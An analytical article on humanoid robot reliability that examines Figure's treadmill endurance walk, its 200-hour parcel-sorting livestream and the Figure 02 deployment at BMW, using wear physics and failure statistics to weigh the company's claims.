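The back-and-forth motion can also damage the bearings in a different way. The balls keep crossing the same short arc and push the grease out of it, so the track may wear even under a light load. Repeating one stride for days is a good way to find this fault.

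Gears let a small, fast motor move a joint slowly and with more force. With a reduction of 50 to 1, the knee's 250,000 revolutions would take 12.5 million revolutions of the motor. As the gear teeth rub together, they lose a little metal, which leaves play in the joint. Some robots use strain-wave gears, in which the motor bends a thin steel cup out of round twice per revolution. In this example the cup would flex 25 million times, well past the point where engineers usually stop a fatigue test on steel. If Figure 03's legs contain such gears, 13 days is a long test for them, though at light loads.

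### Cables, motors and software

Each stride also bends the wires that cross the hip, knee and ankle. Copper hardens as it bends, and the strands in a wire break one by one until the signal drops out, at first only in certain leg positions. Cables made for moving machinery often withstand several million bends, but a cable routed around too tight a corner may last only a small fraction of that. Cables and their connectors are probably among the parts most likely to fail within 750,000 strides.

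Motors heat up over the first few hours and then settle at a steady temperature, so a single day would show whether they overheat at this pace. Their insulation ages much more slowly. Manufacturers commonly choose insulation that lasts about 20,000 hours at its maximum temperature, and a rule of thumb halves that life for every 10 °C above it. Even at the maximum temperature, a 13-day walk (312 hours) would use up only 1.6% of the insulation's life. Using up all of it in that time would require the motors to run about 60 °C above the maximum.

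A long run can also expose software faults. If the walking controller runs 1,000 cycles a second and fails to release one byte of memory in each, it will have lost about 1.1 gigabytes after 312 hours, which could crash a small computer. Nobody would notice this leak in a ten-minute demonstration. Other faults take longer than 13 days to appear. For example, a program that counts milliseconds in a 32-bit number reaches the largest value it can hold after 49.7 days.

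### Thirteen days as household use

If a household robot took 5,000 steps a day, about as many as an average person, the treadmill robot's 1.5 million steps would equal 300 days of use. At 2,000 steps a day, which may be more realistic in a small flat, they would equal about two years, and at 15,000 steps a day in a warehouse, 100 days.

Schock writes that a household robot that breaks down after a few weeks is just expensive electronic scrap. The legs would comfortably pass that test if the robot finished the walk on its original parts, but Adcock has not said whether it did.

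The conversion works only for parts that wear with each step. Computers, cooling fans and motor insulation age with operating hours, and 312 hours is just 39 days for a robot that works eight hours a day. Other damage, such as rubber hardening, contacts corroding and household dust getting past seals, depends mainly on calendar time, and the walk covered 13 days of that.

### Walking on a belt and on a floor

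As long as the belt moves at a constant speed, each landing on a treadmill loads the robot's leg much as a landing on a level floor would. An observer riding on the belt would see the robot walk forwards over a still surface, and Newton's laws give the same forces for that observer as for someone standing beside the treadmill. For the same reason, a passenger on an airliner flying at a steady 900 km/h can walk down the aisle as easily as down a corridor.

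A robot on a treadmill avoids the air resistance it would meet walking across a floor, but at 0.72 metres a second that would be less than half a newton, compared with the robot's weight of about 600 newtons. The belt matters more. A landing foot slows the belt for an instant before the motor catches up, and the board underneath may bend and soften the impact, so a concrete factory floor would probably be a little harder on the robot's ankles.

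Walking on a treadmill differs from walking around a home mainly because the robot never has to turn, stop or start again. To turn a corner, it twists its hips and pushes sideways against the floor, using joints that hardly move when it walks straight ahead. In a kitchen it may turn, stop and start within a few steps, so 5,000 steps at home are likely to put more varied loads on the legs than 5,000 on a treadmill.

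Stairs and slopes raise the load on the knee. The torque on the knee is roughly the weight on the leg multiplied by the horizontal distance between the knee and the line along which that weight acts. If the distance is 5 cm on level ground, the knee has to supply 30 newton-metres. With the knee well bent on a stair, the distance might be 15 cm and the torque 90 newton-metres. The motor's windings would then produce heat about nine times as fast.

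Falls are even harder on the hardware. If the robot's centre of mass drops by 70 cm, the fall releases about 420 joules, and the robot has to absorb most of it within a few hundredths of a second. The robot may land on a wrist, an elbow or its head, which carry little load during a walk.

The robot also had nothing to pick up, so the walk did not test its fingers. If each leg has six actuators, as is common in humanoids, the walk mainly tested 12 of the robot's 30 actuators, though the arms may have swung in time with the legs.

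### Durable hardware and completed chores

Figure's home trials in September 2026 tested the Figure 03's skill rather than its hardware. The robot completed 56% of its tasks in 30 homes that the company had rented in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to Adcock (2026), it worked there "without any new training".

The table gives the counts from Figure's chart, reproduced in PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026). The last column covers the comparison system, which was not pretrained on Index, Figure's large collection of recorded human activity.

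| Task | Requirement for success | Helix 2.5 | Without Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the bed | Two pillows and both duvet corners at the head of the bed, duvet spread out | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
| Fold towels | Four towels folded and in the basket | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
| Tidy the living room | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
| All tasks | | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

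"Without any new training" means that Figure did not train the robot further for these homes or objects. It had already trained the robot in the chores elsewhere, with a separate version of the model for each chore, and kept the three versions fixed for all 30 homes. An AI model and then a person checked that the toys, towels and bedding had not appeared in the training data for the chores. The beds and sofas were already in the homes.

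A trial failed if a person made even one safety intervention, according to Wallstreetcn's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*. If success with each toy were independent, a 40% chance of putting away all 14 toys would mean a 94% chance with each one. Koetsier (2026) asks in *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump* whether Figure can reach 95% within a few more months. For the toys, that would require 99.6% success with each one, or about one-seventeenth as many mistakes.

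ifanr's *Figure 让机器人第一次「空手」进陌生人家* (2026) reports that the robot succeeded at least once in every home. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the robot made 14 attempts per home on average. With a success rate of 56%, it would almost certainly succeed at least once in each, unless some homes were far harder than others.

The trials also had time limits of one minute per toy, three minutes per towel, and one minute for each pillow and each side of the duvet. The 420 trials therefore took at most about 72 hours. The robot failed 183 of them, or at least one for every 24 minutes of work. Even if its hardware ran for 312 hours without a fault, a household would see far more unfinished chores than breakdowns.

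A robot that is in working order 99% of the time and completes 56% of its tasks gets through about 55% of the work its owner gives it, so perfect hardware would add only half a percentage point. Durability matters more for Figure's costs, because a broken knee needs a technician, while the owner can pick up a toy the robot left behind. Figure itself does not consider the general-purpose humanoid a solved problem, according to Wallstreetcn.

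### What 312 hours without a failure would prove

Adcock has not said whether the treadmill robot ever failed, so the following calculations apply only if one robot ran for the full 312 hours without failing.

If the failure rate is constant, a robot's chance of walking for 13 days (312 hours) without a failure is e^(−312/MTBF), where MTBF is the mean time between failures in hours. That chance is 73% for a robot with an MTBF of 1,000 hours and 21% for one with an MTBF of 200 hours, so one run without a failure can't rule out a rather unreliable machine.

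Engineers usually report a lower bound instead of a single estimate. For 90% confidence, they look for the MTBF at which a run this good would have only a 10% chance:

e^(−312/MTBF) = 0.1, so MTBF = 312/ln 10 ≈ 135 hours

If the true mean time between failures (MTBF) were below 135 hours, the robot would have had less than a 10% chance of getting through the 13 days. At an MTBF of 135 hours, a robot that works eight hours a day would break down about once every 17 days on average, and a fleet of 1,000 would have about 59 breakdowns a day.

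The robot's mean time between failures (MTBF) may be much higher than this lower bound, because a run without failures sets no upper limit. To show an MTBF of 2,000 hours with 90% confidence, Figure would need 2,000 × ln 10, or about 4,600, robot-hours without a failure. One robot would need 192 days, but 15 robots could do it in the same 13 days. Figure built about 15 robots every two days, on average, between May and July 2026.

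If the robot failed once during the 312 hours and technicians fixed it, the lower bound on its MTBF would fall from 135 hours to about 80. The calculation is the same except that it uses the probability of at most one failure instead of none. With one failure allowed, Figure would need about 7,800 robot-hours to show an MTBF of 2,000 hours.

These numbers are for slow, level walking with empty hands, and they hold only if Figure picked the robot at random. If the company started five robots and Adcock reported only on the one that lasted longest, the lower bound would again be about 80 hours, even though that robot never failed.

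### Failure risk that grows with age

A constant failure rate suits faults that strike at random, such as a software crash. Bearings, gears and cables become more likely to fail as they age. The Weibull model allows for this:

*R*(*t*) = e^(−(*t*/*η*)^*β*)

*R*(*t*) is the probability of surviving to time *t*, *η* sets the time scale, and *β* is the shape parameter. The failure rate is constant when *β* is 1 and rises in proportion to age when *β* is 2, so in the second case a robot is twice as likely to fail in its 200th hour as in its 100th.

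The failure-free run gives the same starting point for any shape. If the chance of surviving 312 hours were below 10%, the result would be surprising, so the 90% lower bound on *R*(312) is 10%. Fixing the curve at that point gives the bound at other times:

*R*(*t*) ≥ 0.1^((*t*/312)^*β*)

For 100 hours and a shape of 1, the exponent is 100/312, or 0.32, and the bound is 0.1^0.32, or 48%. For a shape of 2, the exponent is 0.32 squared, or 0.10, and the bound rises to 79%.

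| Operating time | Lower bound, shape 1 | Lower bound, shape 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 hours | 69% | 94% |
| 100 hours | 48% | 79% |
| 200 hours | 23% | 39% |
| 312 hours | 10% | 10% |
| 624 hours | 1% | 0.01% |

The figures for shape 2 are better only because it assumes that parts fail mostly when they are old. Under that assumption, a robot that reached 312 hours was probably in little danger during its first 100, but its risk of failure keeps rising after 312.

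Figure can't tell which shape is right from one run without a failure. It would have to learn that from parts that broke at known ages, for instance on the actuator testers at its factory. The shape could also differ from part to part. It is below 1 when assembly faults cause most failures, because the faulty robots fail early.

The choice of shape affects how Figure should plan its tests. To show with 90% confidence that at least 90% of robots survive 312 hours, the company could run 22 robots for 13 days each without a failure. It could instead run one robot without a failure for about 284 days if the shape is 1, or about 61 days if the shape is 2, since doubling the run then provides as much evidence as quadrupling the number of robots. Testing one robot is cheaper, but it can't measure how much robots from the same production line differ.

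### Testing one robot to destruction

Adcock's stated aim was to find faults, and one robot can be enough for that. If a knee gear strips after 600,000 strides, an engineer can open the joint, see which teeth failed first, and check whether the load, the material or the grease was the cause. Figure can then correct the part before it builds thousands more. If fifteen robots all finished without a fault, Figure would have a better MTBF but no faults to correct.

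If Figure had planned from the start to run the robot until its first failure, a breakage would not weaken the statistical result. Suppose the robot failed at exactly 312 hours. With a constant failure rate, the lower bound on its mean time between failures (MTBF) would still be 135 hours. The failure would also set an upper bound of about 2,960 hours, because a robot with a higher MTBF would have had less than a 10% chance of failing so soon.

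The first part to break is not always the weakest, however. Imagine a robot with 30 actuators that fail at random, one of them ten times as often as each of the others. That actuator would fail first only about a quarter of the time (10 in 39). The first failure is a more reliable sign of the weakest part when parts fail from wear. If every knee gear of a given design wears out at around 600,000 strides and everything else lasts for millions, a knee gear will nearly always fail first.

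If one of the robot's knees breaks, checking the other helps engineers find the cause. If the left knee breaks and the same damage is starting in the right knee, which has done the same 600,000 strides, the design is probably too weak. If the right knee looks new, a bad part or an assembly mistake is more likely, and the next robot may break somewhere else.

Engineers can learn from the surviving parts too. For example, the play in an ankle gear might have grown from 1 to 1.5 units since the start, with a limit of 3. At a steady rate of wear, it would reach that limit after about 3 million strides, or 1,200 days at 5,000 steps a day. The estimate would be rough, because wear often speeds up towards the end, but Figure would learn more about the ankle from it than from the distance walked.

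Even a thorough inspection would reveal only which part is weakest in walking. The forearm failed most often on the Figure 02 robots at BMW, and treadmill walking barely tests it.

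## The 200-hour parcel-sorting run

In May 2026, five months before the treadmill walk, Figure livestreamed a team of Figure 03 robots sorting parcels at its San Jose headquarters. The company had planned an eight-hour shift, but the robots worked for about 200 hours.

The stream was a reply to Scott Walter, who co-founded the simulation company Deneb Robotics in 1985. Walter argued that humanoids would have "limited utility" until they could work a full shift without human help. Glitchwire's *Figure's F.03 Humanoids Run 24 Hours Without a Failure* (2026) reports that he also wanted the robots to match human speed. According to RoboHorizon's *Figure CEO Claims 8-Hour Autonomous Shifts, Vows Livestream to Prove It* (2026), Adcock claimed that Figure's robots had already worked a full shift without human help and promised a livestream to prove it. Figure started the stream on 13 May.

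### The task and the count

The robot stood at a conveyor belt, found the barcode on a parcel, picked the parcel up and laid it on the belt with the barcode facing down. In a real depot, a scanner under the belt could read the code. The parcels were soft bags and boxes. Timm (2026), in *Figure 03 8 hour shift livestream (sorting packages)*, a set of viewer's notes on a robotics mailing list, assumed that the belt carried the parcels back to the start for the robots to sort again. If so, the robots repeatedly handled parcels with the same shapes and labels, which varied less than a depot's parcels would.

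Adcock reported no failures in the first eight hours, so Figure let the robots continue. They were still sorting after 17 hours, when Ticong (2026) wrote *Figure AI’s Robots Work 17-Hour Shift, Sort 22,000 Packages*. After 24 hours, Adcock called the run "uncharted territory", according to Jungco's (2026) *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo*. By the end of the third day, Figure planned to continue until a robot broke down, according to OODA Loop's *Figure AI’s humanoid robots sort 88,000 packages in 72 hours*. The Rundown Robotics' *Figure’s humanoid bingewatch is still ongoing* describes the same plan on day five.

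According to heise online's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment*, the robots had handled 249,560 parcels when the run ended at 200 hours, and Adcock said that no robot had failed. The run therefore doesn't show how long a robot could sort before failing.

The table divides the elapsed time by the parcel count at several points. All the counts except the last are rounded.

| Hours | Parcels | Seconds per parcel | Source |
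|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 22,000 | 2.8 | Ticong |
| 24 | 28,000 | 3.1 | Jungco |
| 30 | 38,000 | 2.8 | Jungco |
| 40 | 50,000 | 2.9 | Jungco |
| 72 | 88,000 | 2.9 | OODA Loop |
| 110 | 140,000 | 2.8 | The Rundown Robotics |
| 200 | 249,560 | 2.9 | heise online |

The small differences probably come from rounding and from counts that were slightly out of date. Over the whole run, the robots handled a parcel every 2.9 seconds on average, or about 1,250 an hour, including handovers and pauses. The counts show no slowdown like the treadmill robot's after day nine. But a steady pace is weaker evidence about wear here, because Figure could swap out any robot that was slowing down.

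### Taking turns at the belt

Adcock explained the handovers in a Bloomberg interview on 15 May, which appears in The Star's *Robotics CEO vows no intervention in humanoids' viral trial run* (2026). When the working robot's battery ran low, it signalled for a replacement and walked to a wireless charger, and another robot took its place. He said the system ran on four-hour battery cycles. Figure rates the battery at five hours, so a robot that left after four would still have had about a fifth of its charge.

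On the first day, however, Timm saw the robots swap every hour, with two waiting behind the one at work. Timm suggested that the battery lasted only an hour at this pace, or that the robot needed to cool down. A one-hour battery life conflicts with Adcock's figure of four hours. Cooling is more plausible, because sorting uses the motors in the arms and hands every few seconds. Figure may also have lengthened the turns before Adcock gave the interview.

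If the robots swapped every hour, the run would have needed about 200 handovers, or about 50 if they swapped every four hours. At each handover, one robot had to walk to a charger and line up its feet with the coils, while another moved to where it could reach both the parcels and the belt. At the rated draw of 460 watts, the sorting used about 92 kWh, or 40 full batteries.

Two robots could probably have kept the belt supplied. Charging takes a little over an hour, so on a four-hour cycle the second robot would be ready long before the first ran low. A third allowed longer cooling periods and served as a spare. Figure has also rotated robots this way for other work at its headquarters. The Rundown Robotics describes seven robots there stepping onto charging docks and handing over tasks as their batteries ran down.

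### How many robots took part

Press reports variously name three, four or five robots. Adcock named Bob, Frank and Gary in his post on 14 May, the second day. Fox News' *Humanoid robots work nonstop package test* explains that viewers had invented the names and Figure then put name tags on the robots.

Timm reports that Rose replaced Frank that afternoon, which explains Jungco's total of four. The Rundown Robotics adds a fifth name, Jim, and heise online lists the robots as Bob, Jim and Rose. These reports are consistent if three robots shared the work at any one time and at least five took part over the eight days. A sixth may have taken part, since Timm says Bob joined during the first day.

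The sorting took about 200 robot-hours in total, regardless of how many robots shared it. If Bob took every third turn throughout, it sorted for about 67 hours and handled about 83,000 parcels. The treadmill test lasted 312 hours, so if one robot did all of it, that robot worked more than four times as long as Bob.

### The contest with an intern

Figure also staged a ten-hour contest between its robot and an intern named Aime. Aime won by 12,924 parcels to 12,732, according to ProPakistani's *Human Intern Beats Humanoid Robot at Its Own Game* (2026). Aime averaged 2.79 seconds a parcel and the robot 2.83. The robot took the lead around the fifth hour, after Aime went to the bathroom, but Aime later regained it.

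The intern won by 192 parcels, or about nine minutes of work. Adcock responded that "this is the last time a human will ever win". According to heise online, the contest put far more physical strain on the intern than on the robot.

Both averages cover the full ten hours, so Aime worked faster than 2.79 seconds a parcel between breaks. If the breaks totalled an hour, Aime averaged 2.5 seconds while sorting. The robot's average leaves no time for charging, since 12,732 parcels at 2.83 seconds each take ten hours. Its battery lasts four or five hours, so unless Figure connected it to a cable, Aime was competing against several robots taking turns.

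The published result compares only speed, so a fast sorter who often leaves the barcode facing sideways could beat a slower one who gets every parcel right.

### What counted as a failure

During the first two days, Adcock wrote of "zero failures". At the end, the claim was that the robots had not had a single "hardware failure", as worded in an Interesting Engineering report quoted by Human Progress. The later claim is narrower because it does not rule out stops caused by software faults.

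Adcock described some of the stoppages. If a robot got stuck or met a situation too unlike its training, Helix reset it automatically, and viewers would occasionally see this on the stream. A robot with a software or hardware problem would walk to maintenance while another took over. Glitchwire quotes Adcock's explanation of the resets alongside the claim of no failures, so he evidently did not count a reset as a failure.

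Bettors on Polymarket, a site where people wager on future events, used a stricter rule that anyone watching could check. According to Struct's *Will Figure's F.03 robots run for at least 200 hours without failure* (2026), the run failed if the parcel counter did not rise for two consecutive minutes. The table compares this rule with Adcock's apparent usage.

| Event | Did it happen? | Failure in Adcock's usage | Failure under the betting rule |
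|---|---|---|---|
| Barcode facing the wrong way | Yes | No | No |
| Parcel dropped | Yes | No | No |
| Automatic reset | Yes | No | If the counter stopped for two minutes |
| Robot leaves with a fault, another takes over | Unknown | Unclear | If the counter stopped for two minutes |
| Jammed belt | Unknown | Probably not | If the counter stopped for two minutes |

The fourth row matters because Frank left on the second day, and Gary is missing from heise online's list. Timm found no explanation for Frank's departure. Figure may have wanted to inspect the robot or use another one. But if Frank had a worn wrist, a count of hardware failures should include that failure, even though the workstation kept running without the robot.

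The betting prices hint that the line did stop at some point. A contract that paid a dollar if the run lasted between 100 and 200 hours without a failure rose to 99 cents, according to Orrery's *The market moved*. The contract for 200 hours or more fell to one cent, as Orrery (2026) shows. An interruption of the video would not by itself have counted, under the terms in Struct's *How long will Figure's F.03 Robots Run Without Failure?*

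This is weak evidence of a stop and even weaker evidence that a robot broke. Only 88 people traded the 200-hour contract, for about $8,000 in total. An empty parcel hopper would stop the counter just as a failed arm would. Adcock's claim about hardware could be true even if the line paused for several minutes. In the Bloomberg interview he spoke of "almost no downtime", which allows for short pauses.

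Adcock's other statements about faults make a run without a hardware failure believable. In Sourcery's *Brett Adcock, CEO of Figure*, he says that Figure 01 ran for about an hour before a fault, that Figure 02 had roughly one fault a day, and that Figure 03 has faults weekly across the whole fleet. If that meant one fault a week among seven robots, three robots would have about a 60% chance of running for 200 hours without a fault, and a better chance if the fleet was larger. By the method used for the treadmill walk, 200 failure-free robot-hours would support, with 90% confidence, a mean time between failures of at least 87 hours.

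### Sorting errors

The total of 249,560 is the number of parcels that the robots put on the belt, including those with the barcode facing the wrong way. Figure has not published an error rate for the run, and viewers disagreed about how high it was.

Timm found the robots almost perfect with soft bags but saw many boxes with the label facing sideways and saw one bag fall off the belt. Messerschmidt (2026), who forwarded Timm's notes to another robotics club, also saw several boxes the wrong way round. Karim Virani, a member of that club, saw one error in five minutes and thought the robots were very accurate.

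At the run's average pace, five minutes covers about 100 parcels, so Virani's count suggests an error rate of about 1%, but the sample is too small to rule out 5%. It may also have contained mostly bags, which would explain why Virani and Messerschmidt formed different impressions.

Adcock told Bloomberg that Figure's goal was a 90% success rate in turning parcels for the scanner. At that rate, the robots would have laid about 25,000 of the 249,560 parcels wrongly. In a depot, people or another machine would have to deal with about 125 parcels an hour that the scanner could not read. At a 1% error rate, there would be about 12 an hour. A customer deciding how many workers the robots could replace would need to know the actual error rate.

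### Remote control and other objections

Many viewers suspected that people were secretly steering the robots, a practice called teleoperation. The IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Robots in Society, Business and Culture* (2026) notes numerous livestream comments saying so. According to TechRadar's *Figure AI streamed humanoid robots sorting packages for 8 hours straight*, one robot appeared to touch its head, which some took as a sign of an operator adjusting a virtual-reality headset.

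Adcock denied any teleoperation. He said the robot sometimes raised its left hand to keep it out of the way as it turned for parcels, and that viewers would see this every time it turned. TechRadar sided with Figure, arguing that the company had no reason to lie. That argument is poor because a company valued at $39 billion for its autonomous robots has a lot to lose by admitting to remote control.

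There are better reasons to think teleoperation is unlikely. Figure trained its controller on recorded human movement, so the robots could make a human-looking gesture without a human operator. People also tend to work much more slowly when operating a robot than with their own hands, and these robots nearly matched Aime for ten hours. An outside inspector with access to the robots' network connections could have settled the matter.

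Timm at first suspected that the stream was a recording, but partly withdrew the suggestion as it neared 24 hours. Other critics accepted that the robots worked by themselves but doubted the value of the test. The roboticist Ayanna Howard compared it to a science project, according to Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream*, citing Business Insider. Her complaints included misplaced barcodes and the narrowness of the task.

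Marco Walther, another member of Messerschmidt's club, questioned using a humanoid at all. The workstation looked permanent, so a company could mount cameras above the belt and fix a pair of robot arms on each side. Walther expected this arrangement to nearly double the output, with less complexity and no batteries. Virani replied that the stream was only a test of repeatability. He argued that a humanoid would be useful where a company has not installed dedicated machinery and a temporary worker has called in sick.

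Walther's objection is convincing for this belt. Virani's reply depends on how easily the robot can change jobs, and eight days of one job provide almost no evidence about that.

### A team at one workstation

A robot with a failing wrist could leave the sorting belt and the parcel count would keep rising, but a leg failure on the treadmill would halt the distance count until someone repaired or replaced the robot.

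A spare robot can make a workstation much more reliable than any one of its robots. Suppose a belt has three robots and needs two in working order, so that one can charge while the other sorts. If each is in working order 95% of the time and their faults are independent, at least two will be in working order 99.3% of the time. Bringing in replacements, as Figure did with Rose, raises this further.

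The dependability of the workstation may matter most to a depot. Covering one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or just over four people working 40 hours each, and Figure covered it with three robots at a time. The depot would still have to pay to repair whichever robot walked away.

The two tests also wore different joints. The parcel robots used their legs mostly to stand at the belt, while their arms and hands repeated much the same movements every 2.9 seconds. Bob sorted about 83,000 parcels, roughly a ninth of the 750,000 loads on each leg in the treadmill test, but sorting worked the fingers and wrists, which the walk barely used. By Timm's timings, each robot also spent two hours away from the belt after every hour of sorting, which gave its motors time to cool.

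## Figure 02 at BMW's Spartanburg plant

Figure 02, the previous model, worked at BMW's car plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, for much of 2025. The robots had to fit in with a working production line, whereas Figure chose the conditions for both the parcel run and the treadmill walk. Figure has named the robot part that failed most often at the plant.

### Loading the welding fixture

The robot worked in the body shop, where other machines weld sheet metal into car bodies. It did a loading job that a person normally does. In each cycle, it took three metal parts from racks or bins and placed them on a welding fixture, a frame that holds them in position. Industrial robot arms then welded the parts and fed them into the main line.

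Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* lists three targets. A full cycle could take up to 84 seconds, including 37 seconds for loading once the fixture's door had opened. Figure 02 had to put all three parts in the right place in more than 99% of the cycles in a shift. It had to place parts to within 5 mm in two seconds. It also had to finish each shift with no interventions.

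If success on each part were independent of the others, the accuracy target would require about 99.7% success per part. A ten-hour shift allows about 430 cycles of 84 seconds, so the robot could fail four cycles and still meet the target.

Figure did not publish the robot's results against any of these targets. It does say that "every intervention logged" shaped its later work, so people evidently had to step in at least sometimes.

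Figure reports totals of more than 90,000 parts, 30,000 BMW X3 cars and 1,250 hours of running time. At three parts a cycle, 90,000 parts make 30,000 cycles, so the robots probably loaded one set of three parts for each car. Over 1,250 hours, that averages one set every 150 seconds. At 84 seconds a cycle, the same work would have taken 700 hours. The robots may still have met the 84-second target whenever the line was moving, because the 1,250 hours could include waiting, line stoppages and practice.

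### From a trial to daily shifts

BMW and Figure announced their agreement in January 2024. That summer, Figure 02 loaded sheet metal at Spartanburg in a several-week trial, according to Torka in *Successful test of humanoid robots at BMW Group Plant Spartanburg*. By the time BMW announced the result, the robots had left the plant, and BMW had no definite timetable for bringing them back.

Figure 02 robots were back at the plant by February 2025, when a BMW spokesperson told Fortune that one was practising outside production hours. It began loading parts for real cars in March. Figure says the whole deployment lasted 11 months, with ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday.

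The robots cannot have worked full shifts for all of that time, because 1,250 hours at ten hours a day is only 125 shifts, or 25 working weeks. This agrees with a less prominent phrase in Figure's report, "six months of daily runtime". The other five months were presumably mostly for testing and practice.

### The same step count in nine days

Figure estimates that the robots took more than 1.2 million steps at BMW and covered more than 200 miles (322 km), but it does not explain how it made the estimate. heise online's *Humanoid robot Figure 02 helps build over 30,000 BMW X3s* calls the steps "robot movements", which could include arm movements, but Figure wrote "robot steps".

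The treadmill robot reached 1.2 million steps in nine days. The table compares the two, using Figure's minimum values for BMW.

| | Figure 02 at BMW | Figure 03 on the treadmill, first nine days |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 1,250 hours | 216 hours |
| Steps | 1.2 million | 1.2 million |
| Distance | 322 km | 560 km |
| Steps per hour | 960 | 5,600 |
| Length of a step | 0.27 m | 0.47 m |
| Parts handled | 90,000 | None |

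Figure 03 took almost six times as many steps per hour on the treadmill as Figure 02 did at the plant. For parts that wear with every step, nine days on the treadmill were therefore equivalent to about six months of factory shifts.

But the robots at BMW walked differently. They took about 40 steps and covered about 11 metres per car, or about 27 cm per step, which suggests a lot of shuffling, turning and lining up at the rack and the fixture. These movements load the legs in more varied ways than walking straight ahead, and the robots were often holding metal while making them.

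The BMW robots also warmed up and cooled down at least 125 times if they worked full shifts, while a robot that walks around the clock may warm up only once. These temperature changes damage electronics because a circuit board and the components soldered to it expand by different amounts, which strains the solder joints. A nine-day walk is therefore a poor test for this damage, even in the legs.

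The step total may also cover more than one robot. Figure says it delivered "robots" to the plant and used calibration tools to keep their performance consistent. If two robots shared the work equally, each would have taken about 600,000 steps.

### How the forearm failed

Figure reports "minimal hardware failures" at BMW and names the forearm as the most common point of failure. It gives no failure count for the forearm or for the robot as a whole.

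Any estimate of Figure 02's reliability depends heavily on the number of failures. Five failures in 1,250 hours would give a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 250 hours, and Figure could claim with 90% confidence that the true value was at least 135 hours. A 312-hour treadmill walk without a failure would support the same claim. Adcock's rough estimate of one Figure 02 fault a day would mean about 125 faults over 125 shifts, which is hard to call minimal unless he was including software faults or describing an earlier period.

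Figure 02's wrist can bend up and down, tilt from side to side and turn over independently, like a human's. The actuators for these three movements, their wiring and a circuit board all had to fit in a forearm of roughly human size, which left little room for thicker cables, gentler bends or cooling.

It also traps heat. Figure hasn't published the forearm's dimensions or heat output, but suppose, for illustration, that it is a cylinder 25 cm long and 8 cm across, and its motors and electronics give off 15 watts. In still air, its surface would settle at about 24 °C above room temperature, and the parts inside would be hotter. Doubling the heat to 30 watts would roughly double the rise. A larger forearm would stay cooler, but it would be heavier and harder to get into a bin.

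To turn the wrist, the main computer sent a message down the arm to the circuit board, where a microcontroller (a small computer on a single chip) passed it to the correct actuator. Readings from the wrist presumably returned by the same route. The wiring included cables that bend as the joint moves, which Figure calls dynamic cabling.

A fault anywhere along this route can disable a wrist even when its motors and gears work. If the board overheats and stops, the main computer may lose contact with every wrist actuator in that arm. If a cable is worn, the robot might pick up a part normally and then lose control of its wrist while turning towards the fixture. A technician who tests the arm in another position may find nothing wrong.

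Figure does not say whether the board, the cables or something else usually failed first. Heise online links the forearm's weakness to thermal stress, which is plausible, but Figure lists heat only as one of the difficulties in designing a forearm. Figure's decision to remove the board and the cables is the best clue that both were causing trouble.

### The redesigned wrist

In Figure 03, the company removed the distribution board and the dynamic cabling. The motor controller in each wrist, which regulates the current to the motors, now communicates directly with the main computer.

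Removing the board eliminates its failures, whereas a better board might only have made them less frequent. It also frees space and leaves engineers with one less part to cool. The motor controller still has to work close to warm motors, however, and Figure has not explained how power and signals now reach the moving wrist without a bending cable. One common solution is to run wires through the hollow centre of a joint, where they twist a little instead of bending sharply.

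Figure launched Figure 03 in October 2025, about six months after Figure 02 began loading parts for real cars. The forearm faults must have appeared early enough for engineers to redesign the wrist, unless Figure already suspected the weakness from its own tests.

The parcel run is the best public evidence on the new wrist, but its strength depends on whether forearms wear out with operating hours or with the number of objects handled. Suppose the old forearm failed five times at BMW. If failures depend on hours, robots with the old design would have had a 45% chance of sorting parcels for 200 hours without a forearm failure, so Adcock's report of no hardware failures would be weak evidence of improvement. If failures depend on objects handled, that chance would have been about one in a million, because the robots sorted nearly three times as many parcels as there were parts at BMW. The truth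 is probably somewhere in between. A sheet-metal part may also strain a wrist more than a parcel does.

### BMW's account and Figure's

In February 2026 the BMW Group gave the same totals as Figure: about 1,250 operating hours, more than 90,000 parts, about 1.2 million steps and more than 30,000 cars. BMW's agreement makes the numbers more credible, especially the number of cars, which BMW can check against its own production records. BMW probably had no separate count of the steps.

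BMW says the deployment lasted ten months, while Figure says 11. Both numbers appear in a BMW press release by Torka, *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, because it quotes Adcock. The companies may have started counting at different points. BMW's account also makes the workload sound greater than it was, since ten months of ten-hour weekday shifts would come to more than 2,100 hours.

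The disagreement over scale was more serious. In February 2025 Adcock wrote on LinkedIn that a "fleet" of robots was performing "end-to-end operations" for BMW. BMW's spokesperson told Fortune that only one robot worked at a time, and only outside production hours. Even after the move to live production, a single robot did the same limited job. A video Adcock posted at the end of March showed a second Figure robot standing idle beside the working one. BMW would not say what the second robot was for, and Figure did not answer Fortune's questions.

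"Fleet" could be a fair description if several robots took turns, but "end-to-end operations" is much harder to justify for practising one loading task after hours. Figure's final report is more careful than Adcock's posts were, and its totals are consistent with a single workstation.

BMW calls the project a pilot, and its lessons are more about the factory than the robot. BMW found that it had to involve its IT, workplace safety, production and logistics staff early. Movements the robot learned in the laboratory transferred to stable shift work faster than the company expected. BMW deliberately chose the body shop, which was already highly automated and had staff used to new machinery, so another department might find the change harder.

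BMW's account does not mention the forearm or any other hardware fault. BMW says the robots delivered "measurable added value" but does not give a measurement of that value. Neither company has published what the robots cost to run or how often a technician had to repair them.

### The end of the Figure 02 fleet

Figure began retiring Figure 02 when its robots came back from BMW. On 30 September 2026 it announced that most of the fleet was gone, with only a few robots left in storage. Figure AI's *F.02 Decommission* (2026) explains that maintaining the old robots no longer made sense as the number of Figure 03s grew.

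The actor Arnold Schwarzenegger suggested melting the robots. Foundries in the United States and Mexico refused to let robots with lithium-ion batteries near their furnaces, so Figure shipped them to Imatra, Finland. There, the robots jumped into the molten steel themselves, using a new controller that Figure had trained in simulation. Figure filmed the event. *Horde of Obsolete Humanoid Robots Made to Hurl Themselves Into Vat* (Wilkins, 2026) treats it as a promotional stunt. The company is selling objects machined from the resulting metal.

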